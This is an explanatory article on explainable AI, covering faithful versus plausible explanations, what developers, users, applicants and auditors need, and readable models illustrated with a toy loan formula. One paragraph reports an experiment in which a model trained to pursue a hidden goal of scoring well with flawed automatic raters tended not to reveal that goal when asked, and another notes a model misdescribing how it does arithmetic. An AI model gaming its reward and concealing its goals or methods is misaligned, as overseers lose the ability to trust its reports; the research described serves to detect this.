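# What people need from explanations of AI models to find errors, bias and safety problems

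## What it means to explain a model's behaviour

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model produces its outputs, in terms a person can follow. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops such explanations. People want them for many reasons, such as satisfying a regulator or reassuring a customer. The most demanding use is finding out what is wrong with a model. Those who try to do this include the model's developers, the users who work with its outputs, the people it is used to judge, and outside auditors.

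In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. Machine learning did away with hand-written rules. In the 2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme to build models that their human operators could understand, without a large loss of performance. Around the same time, two papers shaped the academic debate. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and showed that it covered several different ideas. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked researchers to test explanations with people doing real tasks where possible and simplified tasks otherwise, and to rely on formal measures mainly for kinds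 of model that had already passed a test with people.

### Trained models and their test scores

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray, and returns an output, such as a score or a diagnosis. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple credit model may have a dozen of them, and a large language model has billions. During training, a program runs the function on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, so no programmer writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs.

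A model's builders can inspect every parameter and replay every multiplication and still not know how the model works. In a large model, no single number corresponds to a reason. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

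Builders get a test score for a model by setting some examples aside before training, running the finished model on them and counting how often it is right. This score is enough for many systems. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes do little harm or if use in the field has already shown that it works reliably. They give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

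A model with a good test score can still have a serious fault, which the test often misses because its examples come from the same source as the training examples. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive, and testing the model on the same records could not have revealed this danger.

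The same thing happens with text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences, because they had found some regularity in how people had written the examples. Two models can therefore have identical scores even if one does the task and the other exploits a quirk of the test.

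A high average can also hide poor accuracy for a small group. Suppose a lender tests a model on 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom belong to a minority. If the model is right for 97% of the majority and 57% of the minority, its overall accuracy is still (9,215 + 285) / 10,000, or 95%.

The score also leaves out some of what people care about. In Lipton's hiring example, an employer wants productivity but also ethics and legality, which nobody knows how to turn into a number to optimise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) before release is inadequate because some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

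### A loan model small enough to check by hand

The ideas that follow are easier to pin down on a toy example. A lender scores each applicant by the formula

Score = 50 + 10·I − 20·M − 10·P − 10·M·P

where I = 1 if the applicant's income is above the median, M = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and P = 1 if the applicant lives in district D. Each is 0 otherwise. The lender approves a score of 45 or more. With three yes-or-no inputs there are only eight possible applicants.

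| Income above median (I) | Missed payment (M) | Lives in D (P) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 50 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 60 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 40 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 50 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 30 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 10 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 20 | refuse |

The applicant in the last row has I = M = P = 1. The score starts at 50, gains 10 for income, loses 20 for the missed payment and 10 for the district, and loses another 10 because M·P = 1. The final score is 20, and the lender refuses the loan. The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on another. A missed payment lowers the score by 20 points outside district D and by 30 points inside it.

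### Kinds of explanation

The loan model is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read and follow its structure without a separate explanation. But Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules, which people tend to call interpretable by nature, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers also disagree about whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate.

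A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. For example, if the lender kept the formula secret, an outsider could still submit invented applications, change one answer at a time and work out which answers affect the score. Most methods for large models are more elaborate, but they also produce an explanation that is separate from the model and may not match it.

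Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, like the sum that led to 20 above. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs, as the formula and the table do. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who needs a justification for one rejected loan wants a local explanation, while someone looking for bias may want a global one. People can easily mistake one kind for the other. For example, "the missed payment lowered the score by 30 points" is true of the applicant in the last row but false of anyone outside district D.

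Researchers do not use "interpretability" and "explainability" consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some reverse the order, and others use the two words interchangeably. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, report that there is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

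### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. An explanation can have either one without the other.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, on a range of tasks, including adding 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. Yet when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, in which the 1 is carried. Because the answer is correct and the explanation is plausible, a reader has no reason to suspect that the model used a different method. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain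 arithmetic from text written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Anthropic also says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes is the model's real reasoning. They argue that the worst explanation in this setting may be one that is plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it convinces the judge but doesn't reflect how the model reached its prediction. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

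Nor does it help to check whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their decisions would improve, though every highlight was false as an account of the model. (A critic could reply that such a system is useful all the same. It is, for deciding when to trust the model. It is useless for finding out what is wrong with it.)

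*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves a reader's predictions of what the model will do in similar cases. If an observer hears that the missed payment decided the outcome for the applicant who scored 20, they will predict that the same person with a clean record would get the loan. This is correct, because the score would be 50. If they hear instead that the district decided it, they will predict approval for the same person at another address, which is wrong because the score would be 40.

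Other tests remove parts of the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In a made-up example, a model puts the probability of refusal at 0.9 for anyone with a bankruptcy or a court judgment on file, with no extra penalty for having both, and adds 0.1 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three therefore has a refusal probability of 1. One explanation gives the bankruptcy as the reason, and another gives the short credit history.

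Sufficiency, the first measure, keeps only the input that the explanation names as the cause. The bankruptcy alone gives a probability of 0.9 and the short history alone gives 0.1, so the bankruptcy scores much better. Comprehensiveness deletes the named input and keeps the rest. Without the bankruptcy, the probability stays at 1 because of the court judgment, but without the short history it falls to 0.9, so the short history scores better. The results differ because the measures test different things, not because either is mistaken. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever picks the measure has to justify the choice by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for.

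Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

### Three kinds of fault

A model performs poorly when its answers don't match what really happened. The lender's model performs poorly if it gives low scores to people who would have repaid. The errors may be confined to a single subgroup, like the 500 applicants above, and barely affect average performance.

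Bias means that the model treats some people worse because of a characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, that should play no part. It can do this through a proxy, an input that carries information about the characteristic. In the loan model, two applicants with below-median incomes and clean records score 50 and 40, and they differ only in address. If district D is home mainly to one ethnic group, address is a proxy for ethnicity. A biased model may also be accurate. If people in D do default more often, the penalty for living there could even raise the model's accuracy on test data.

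A single output is rarely enough to tell whether a model is biased. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a male doctor. The translation is valid, since Spanish requires a choice of gender and the masculine is the usual default. It would be evidence of bias if the model chose the masculine *because* the person is a doctor, but nobody can tell that from the sentence alone.

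Unsafe or unintended behaviour is anything a model does that its builders did not want, whether or not a test has a right answer for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail at a complex task. In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of getting high ratings from the flawed automatic scorers used in its training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when they asked about it directly, but they found traces of it in the model's internal activity.

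Errors, bias and safety problems overlap, and the same cause can produce any of them. One such cause is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on a shortcut can give wrong, unfair or dangerous answers, depending on where it is used.

### From an explanation to a fault found

An explanation can expose a fault and lead to a remedy only if it is faithful, it covers the fault, the reader notices the fault, and the reader can act. If each condition is met 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones were, all four are met about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

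Faithfulness comes first because an unfaithful explanation leads the reader to study something other than the model's behaviour. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined heat maps meant to highlight the parts of an image behind a model's output. They replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Some kinds of map changed, as they should. Those from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A developer looking for a fault with such a map would have seen little more than the outlines in the image. Researchers still run this check on newer image models, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

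A faithful explanation can still fail to reveal a fault. In the loan model, the district changes the decision only for applicants with below-median income and no missed payments. An auditor could read truthful explanations of a hundred other decisions, learn that missed payments lead to refusals, and never see a case where the district changed the decision.

Even if an explanation shows the fault, someone has to recognise it. "District: −10" means little to a reader who does not know who lives there. Zhong points out that the recipient may not understand an explanation as the sender meant it. Paterakis and colleagues describe how this happens at work. Engineers give managers a ranked list of influential inputs and think they have been transparent, but the managers want to know what would happen if they changed something and whether they can trust the data.

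People act on a fault in different ways depending on their role. Developers can try to change the model, which sometimes works. Lee and colleagues cite a system for grading knee arthritis from X-rays that performed markedly better once medical experts could correct it through concepts they recognised. They also cite attempts to adjust a language model through its internal features that failed on some inputs or had side effects. A refused applicant cannot retrain the model and needs a way to object. Lipton says this requires an explanation whose claims someone could show to be false, and a decision that changes if they are. An applicant told that she missed a payment in March can dispute this with a bank statement, but she has no specific claim to dispute if she is told only that her overall profile fell short.

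## Who asks for explanations, and what each needs to know

An applicant who asks why a lender refused her usually has a comparison in mind, such as a friend who got the loan or the answer she expected. Tim Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that a why-question usually means "why this rather than that?", even if the person mentions only the outcome that surprised them. He also concluded that people who explain something pick one or two causes out of many and fit the answer to what the listener already believes.

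A decision can have more than one true explanation, and the right one depends on which case the person compares it with. In the loan model, an applicant who lives in district D, has a below-median income and has never missed a payment scores 40, but needs 45 to get the loan. Someone just like her outside D scores 50, so compared with that person, she was refused because of her address. A neighbour in D who earns more also scores 50, so compared with the neighbour, she was refused because of her income. According to *Human-friendly Explanations*, people find such comparisons easier to understand than a complete explanation.

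People also ask questions about a model other than "why". In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) sorted the questions people ask into nine types. Here is one question of each type about the same applicant.

| Type | Question | Answer from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model score people? | By the formula, with approval at 45 or more |
| Why | Why did she score 40? | She started at 50 and lost 10 for living in D |
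| Why not | Why did she not get the loan, when someone like her outside D did? | Her address |
| What if | What if she earned more but had missed a payment? | She would score 20, a refusal |
| How to be that | What would have got her the loan? | An above-median income or an address outside D |
| How to still be this | What could change and leave her refused? | Her payment record: with a missed payment she would score 10 |
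| Input | Which past loans did the lender use to build the model? | None |
| Output | Can a loan officer overrule the score? | None |
| Performance | How often does the model refuse people who would have repaid? | None |

Although the loan model is fully open, people need the lender's data, procedures and test results, as well as the formula, to answer questions about its input, output and performance.

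### How researchers have studied people's needs

For years researchers mostly guessed who needed which explanation. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 papers and listed 29 aims that explanations might serve, such as fairness and safety. They matched the aims to five groups: developers, users, affected people, regulators, and deployers (people who decide to adopt a system, such as hospital managers). When a paper did not say who held an aim, they mostly relied on common sense. Few of the papers had tested their claims. The review cites 26 papers that claim explanations help people find and fix bugs but don't investigate it, and three that do. For fairness, the numbers are 31 and three.

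Interviews give better evidence, though from small groups. Liao and colleagues talked to 20 people who worked on AI product design at IBM, and collected 170 questions from users. Their nine question types covered 124 of these. Another 22 were too specific to one product, and the other 24 included questions about how the system would change over time and what its terms meant. The designers often ranked questions about a single output highest. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance lowest, especially for users without a background in AI.

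Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Most comments were about how a system works in general, and few were about why it made a particular decision. The interviewees also asked about the data more often than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the model was trained on, what biases the data contained, and whether it matched the situation they faced.

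Both results may be right. The IBM designers were thinking of people who use a finished product every day and ask questions when it surprises them, while many of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees had to choose systems, build them or teach others to use them. The disagreement about performance is also smaller than it seems, because the designers doubted that an accuracy figure would help users but thought users should know a system's limitations.

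Neither study interviewed people subject to a model's decisions. The IBM designers spoke on behalf of their users, and Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees all had postgraduate degrees. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that most explanations in use went to the engineers who built the model, for debugging, and that the people affected by the model rarely saw them.

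Hoffman and colleagues also found that different groups differ less in the explanations they need than earlier papers had assumed. All but two of their interviewees had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Legal and procurement staff, for example, may need similar explanations because neither group knows much computer science. "Developer" or "user" is therefore best understood as the job someone is doing when they ask for an explanation. Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got.

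For this reason, designers have begun to work from people's questions. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, collect users' questions, then look up which explanation methods can answer them. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports that some researchers advise data scientists to start even earlier, by asking people what they want to achieve, because it can be hard to discuss the methods with them directly.

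### Developers

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and what to change if it isn't ready. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021) lists questions engineers typically ask: what the model's overall logic is, how the team tested it and on which data, how to make it more robust, and what happens if it malfunctions. It also says engineers need explanations they can trace to the model's internal states, because an explanation produced afterwards may only rationalise the output.

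Developers can run the model as often as they like, so they can answer many of their own questions by changing an input and seeing how the output changes. Several of the IBM designers said that data scientists already debug this way. Langer and colleagues add that information about what led to an output can reveal that the training data contains incorrect records or too few records of some group. Because developers hold the training data and can retrain the model, they are best placed to find and remove a shortcut.

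They need the data as well as the model for this. Suppose that only 12 of the 5,000 people in the lender's records both live in D and have missed a payment. The extra 10-point penalty for such applicants may be due to chance, but the formula would look the same if the penalty were based on 1,200 cases.

Developers are less likely to notice a fault that takes knowledge of the field to recognise. In Lipton's pneumonia example, an engineer might well accept that asthma lowers the risk of death, but a doctor would ask what treatment the patients with asthma had received. The developers Hoffman and colleagues interviewed knew about this problem and asked for access to people experienced in the work the system was meant to support.

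### Users

A loan officer or a doctor has to decide what to do about the case at hand. One of the IBM designers worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. A supply manager can do nothing about a delay caused by bad weather, but a phone call may fix one caused by something small. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the manager needs to know the reason to decide what to do.

Users mostly ask for explanations when an output surprises them, and they want the contrast that Tim Miller describes. The IBM designers found that the available methods were bad at providing it. One designer used LIME, a method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, in a tool for predicting clothing sales. LIME could show that a pair of trousers was predicted not to sell because of its boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold. Designers of text-based systems similarly complained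 that highlighted keywords did not explain why the system had made a mistake.

According to the designers, users could not tell from a confidence score of 67% what they should do next. It can be more useful to know whether a system tends to raise false alarms or miss cases. Doctors will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour, so it matters to them how the developers balanced the two kinds of error.

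Someone designing a tool that finds evidence for decisions such as cancer treatment may also be tempted to present the system's reasoning the way the user would reason. One IBM designer did this for a clinical tool that searches the medical literature. The tool showed doctors the relevant papers and the statements in them for and against a treatment, and the designer felt that the system was more or less no longer a black box. Doctors can check this evidence themselves, but an explanation that copies a doctor's reasoning can be plausible without accurately describing how the system reached its result.

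Many of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees preferred to find things out for themselves. One, who had to present results to a commander, would change one input at a time and compare the result with their own analysis. If they still did not understand the tool, they did not use it. Others asked the developers, and one learned more from a stranger's YouTube videos than from anyone else. Interviewees especially wanted to see cases at the edge of what a system could handle. One recalled companies that pushed AI products but did not want to talk about their limitations.

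Users often know things about a case that are not in the model's input. A loan officer may know that an applicant missed a payment because the bank's system was down. But one officer sees only a fraction of the decisions, so may never notice that the model's unexpected refusals tend to involve applicants from the same district.

### People judged by a model

An applicant who is refused a loan can accept the decision, dispute it, or change something and apply again. To choose, she needs to know which facts the lender used, which of them made the difference, and whom she can ask to review her case. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) judges explanations by whether they let outsiders like her understand, discuss and contest a decision. It recommends interactive methods, which would let her ask her own questions. In some countries she has a legal right to certain information.

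An applicant is often the only person who can tell that a fact about her is wrong. For example, an applicant outside D with an above-median income might have a file that shows a missed payment when she paid on time. She scores 40, and the lender refuses her. With the correct record she would score 60. The developers couldn't find this error by studying the formula, because the formula works as they intended, but the applicant would notice it as soon as she saw "missed payment" on the letter.

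She cannot easily detect bias because she sees only one decision. Even if the letter mentions her address, she cannot tell how many people in D the lender refused or how many of them would have repaid.

Companies also have a reason to withhold some information. Langer and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who asks why she scored badly on a selection test. A full answer might let later applicants cheat, which would make the test useless. This objection is weaker when people can improve an input by doing what the company wants. For example, borrowers can avoid missed payments by paying on time.

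### Auditors and bank supervisors

An auditor decides whether an organisation may keep using a model, and on what conditions, so the auditor needs to know how the model treats many people. The loan formula shows part of this. Among applicants who have never missed a payment, it approves everyone outside D but only those with above-median incomes inside D. If 60% of the applicants with clean records in D earn less than the median, the lender refuses all of that 60% but nobody with a clean record outside D.

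The auditor still needs the share of each ethnic group in D, and the repayment records of similar borrowers, to judge whether the difference is unjustified. The formula doesn't contain these facts about the population and what borrowers later did. For a system that changes often, the auditor also needs a log of which version made which decision. Langer and colleagues point out that an explanation can let a regulator know whether a system is fair without making it any fairer, which requires someone to change the system.

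Auditors can find differences between groups that no single user or applicant could see, as well as gaps in the developers' tests. But they depend on what the organisation shows them, and access is a particular problem for large language models.

Two general documents give auditors some guidance. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI, which help an auditor decide what to ask for. A system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, and these explanations should make sense to the people who receive them and correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth principle, which NIST calls knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its output. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025 by the international standards bodies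 ISO and IEC, helps developers choose how to provide explanations. It starts from what various groups want explanations for, and describes methods that could serve those aims at each stage of a system's life. Neither document sets a minimum score for how accurate an explanation must be.

Bank supervisors have been asking about models for longer than most. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The new guidance, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The supervisors also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management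 Guidance for Banks* (2026). Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI. The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, calls both "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them. The guidance still covers other AI models, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. At a large bank, it would therefore cover the loan formula but not a language model that read an applicant's bank statements and recommended a refusal.

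A separate framework from the OCC (2026) covers that second case. It tells bank examiners how to evaluate generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", and lists credit decisions among the uses. Its components include data governance, testing, performance monitoring and documentation. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* dates it to 4 November 2026 and says it creates no new requirements for banks, though examiners may look for records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. Such records could show an examiner which bank statements the language model read and what it recommended, but not necessarily why it recommended that.

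### Separate explanations or one shared record

Given these differences, a company could write a separate explanation for each audience. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration that does this for loans, with one screen for the customer, another for the loan officer and a third for the data scientist.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes one medical prediction and writes separate explanations for the patient, the clinician and a data scientist. All three explanations are based on the same card, which gives the prediction and a number for how much each input contributed. For each reader, one language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third checks it against the card and can return it for revision up to twice. In one case, the checker rejected a text for a patient that gave hypertension and gender as reasons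 for a positive stroke prediction, although the card showed that both had counted against that prediction.

Tests on diabetes and stroke prediction combined language-model judges with a survey of readers. The system's texts for patients and clinicians beat those of all 11 alternatives, but simpler systems that used a single instruction did better for data scientists. These results show that readers can get a text that suits them, but not that patients or clinicians would spot faulty predictions more often. If the numbers on the card don't accurately reflect how the model works, all three texts will be wrong in the same way.

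*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) argues against both separate explanations and the search for a single best one. It points out that a developer and a regulator can study the same chart of input contributions and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. It proposes one record of each decision that answers several legitimate questions, labels each answer, and clearly shows where the answers differ.

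For the applicant in D who scored 40, such a record might contain three answers. The developer would learn that the model worked as intended, the applicant that a higher income or an address outside D would have got her the loan, and the auditor that the lender would have approved the same person in another district. If each of them got a separate explanation, the lender could leave the address out of the applicant's letter, reasoning fairly that few people will move house to get a loan. She would then never learn the fact that mattered most to the auditor. A shared record lets everyone see that the model worked as intended and that the applicant was refused the loan because of her address.

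A shared record would be longer, and many applicants would not read it. Someone would also have to decide which questions count as legitimate, and the lender has an interest in keeping that list short. But the interviews give the idea some support, because so many people held several roles and wanted the same things explained. A lender could also still write for different readers. Musicco and colleagues already give each audience its own text based on the same evidence, and a lender could do the same and attach the full record to every version, including the answers meant for other readers.

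## Models that can be read directly

The loan formula fits on one line, so anyone with the lender's table can work out why an applicant was refused. Larger models can also be read this way if their builders restrict them to certain forms, commonly decision trees, point-scoring systems or generalized additive models (GAMs). These forms suit data in which each input, such as age or blood pressure, means something on its own.

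### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives the output. Three questions reproduce all eight of the lender's decisions:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment? If so, refuse.
2. If not, does the applicant live in district D? If not, approve.
3. If so, is the applicant's income above the median? If so, approve. Otherwise, refuse.

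The tree has four leaves, and a reader can explain any decision by following one path. It also shows that income matters only for applicants who live in D and have a clean record, which is hard to see in the formula. But it doesn't show the scores, so a refused applicant cannot tell that she was only five points short.

A program that learns a tree from data has to decide which questions to ask and in what order. Most programs choose the best first question, then the best next question on each branch, and never go back to correct a poor early choice. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare two trees for the same standard test problem. CART, a classic program of this kind, grew a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69% of the test examples. A newer program, GOSDT, found one with nine leaves that was right on 73%. It searches for the tree with the lowest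 value of

error rate + C × number of leaves

where the user sets C. If C is 0.01, an extra leaf has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The search gets slow quickly as inputs are added. In 2021 such programs could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. Still, the comparison shows that a tree may be hard to read because of the program that grew it, even if the problem itself is fairly simple.

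### Point-scoring systems

A scoring system gives points for a few facts and compares the total with a threshold. Doctors use such systems because they can add up the points without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reprint one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient who scores more than 1 should have a diagnostic test.

| Fact about the patient | Points |
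|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she should have the test. With normal blood pressure she would score 0 and would not need it. Because the points are small whole numbers, people can easily work out the effect of such changes in their heads.

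Fitting decimal weights and then rounding them to whole numbers can remove small weights that matter in combination. For example, weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25 become 5, 6, 0, 0 and 0, even though twenty weights of 0.25 together matter as much as one weight of 5. Newer programs therefore search for whole-number weights directly. One of them, RiskSLIM, produced the 2HELPS2B score. Rudin and colleagues report that intensive care units use this score in treating critically ill patients.

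The loan model would be a scoring system without its last term, the extra 10-point penalty for applicants who both live in D and have missed a payment. That penalty is an interaction, which a scoring system can include only if someone adds the combination as a separate fact.

### Generalized additive models

The sleep apnoea score treats patients aged 60 and 90 alike, but separates those aged 59 and 60. A GAM, which statisticians introduced in the 1980s, replaces the points with a curve for each input:

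g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i)

Here E[y] is the expected output, b is a baseline, and f_i is the curve for input i. To get a prediction, a reader finds the person's value on each curve and adds the heights to b. The link function g puts the output on a scale where the heights can be added. It leaves the lender's score unchanged. For a probability p, g is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

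*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives figures for a model that predicts death from pneumonia. About 10% of patients die, which is a baseline of −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both, whose other values add nothing, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk of death.

A plain GAM assumes that each input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. An extended version, often written GA²M, adds terms for selected pairs of inputs:

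g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each pairwise term is a grid of numbers, which designers usually show as a heat map. The loan model is the sum of a baseline of 50, three single-input terms (10·I, −20·M and −10·P) and one pairwise term (−10·M·P). An auditor can find the penalty for living in district D for every possible applicant, without running the model, by adding up the terms that contain P. The penalty is 10 points for people with clean records and 20 for people who have missed a payment.

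### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The best-known program for learning GAMs is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of a free Microsoft software package. In its original form, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into bins, and start by predicting the same constant for everyone.
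2. Take one input. Fit a very small decision tree, which may use only that input, to the errors the model still makes. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve.
3. Do the same for the next input, and keep cycling through all of them for many rounds.
4. Freeze the curves. Rank the pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and learn terms for the best pairs in the same way.
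5. Repeat the process on random samples of the data and average the results. The spread between samples gives error bars for each curve.

Suppose an EBM learns from the lender's past scores, and the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. It starts from the average score, 37.5. Applicants with above-median incomes average 42.5, so the first tree pulls their part of the income curve a little way towards +5, and the other part towards −5. After many rounds, the curves settle at ±5 for income, ±12.5 for payment record and ±7.5 for district. Each prediction is still wrong by 2.5 points, and one pairwise term removes that error:

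| | Outside D | In D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Missed payment | +2.5 | −2.5 |

This model gives the same eight scores as the lender's formula but looks different. Its district curve shows a gap of 15 points, which is not the true penalty for anyone. The reader has to combine the curve with the pairwise term to recover the true penalties of 10 points (15 − 5) and 20 points (15 + 5). An EBM's curves are completely faithful because they are the model, but a reader who looks at only one can still draw a false conclusion.

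### The pneumonia model

The asthma case that Lipton describes comes from a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

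In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. Using the pattern to decide who could go home would have put people with asthma at risk.

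The neural networks were trained on the same data, so the researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression instead of the networks. It is a simple additive model with one weight per input, so they could change the asthma weight by hand.

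Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and one for each of ten pairs of inputs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had flagged in the 1990s because the rule-based system had learned no such rules. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

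An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term doesn't push the predictions up or down overall, because training centres every term to average zero over the patients. But deletion is only a partial repair, because the model then treats asthma as irrelevant, when the doctors considered it a serious danger. Redrawing the term is closer to the truth, but someone has to choose how much to raise the risk, and the records mostly describe asthma patients who got prompt treatment.

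Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data and retraining the model does not solve the problem. Other inputs overlap with asthma, and the retrained model can shift part of the effect onto them, where a doctor is less likely to recognise it. He recommends keeping asthma as an input so that its effect ends up in a term that people can find and edit.

Whether the term is a fault depends on what the model is for. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal hospital care would get better forecasts by leaving it in.

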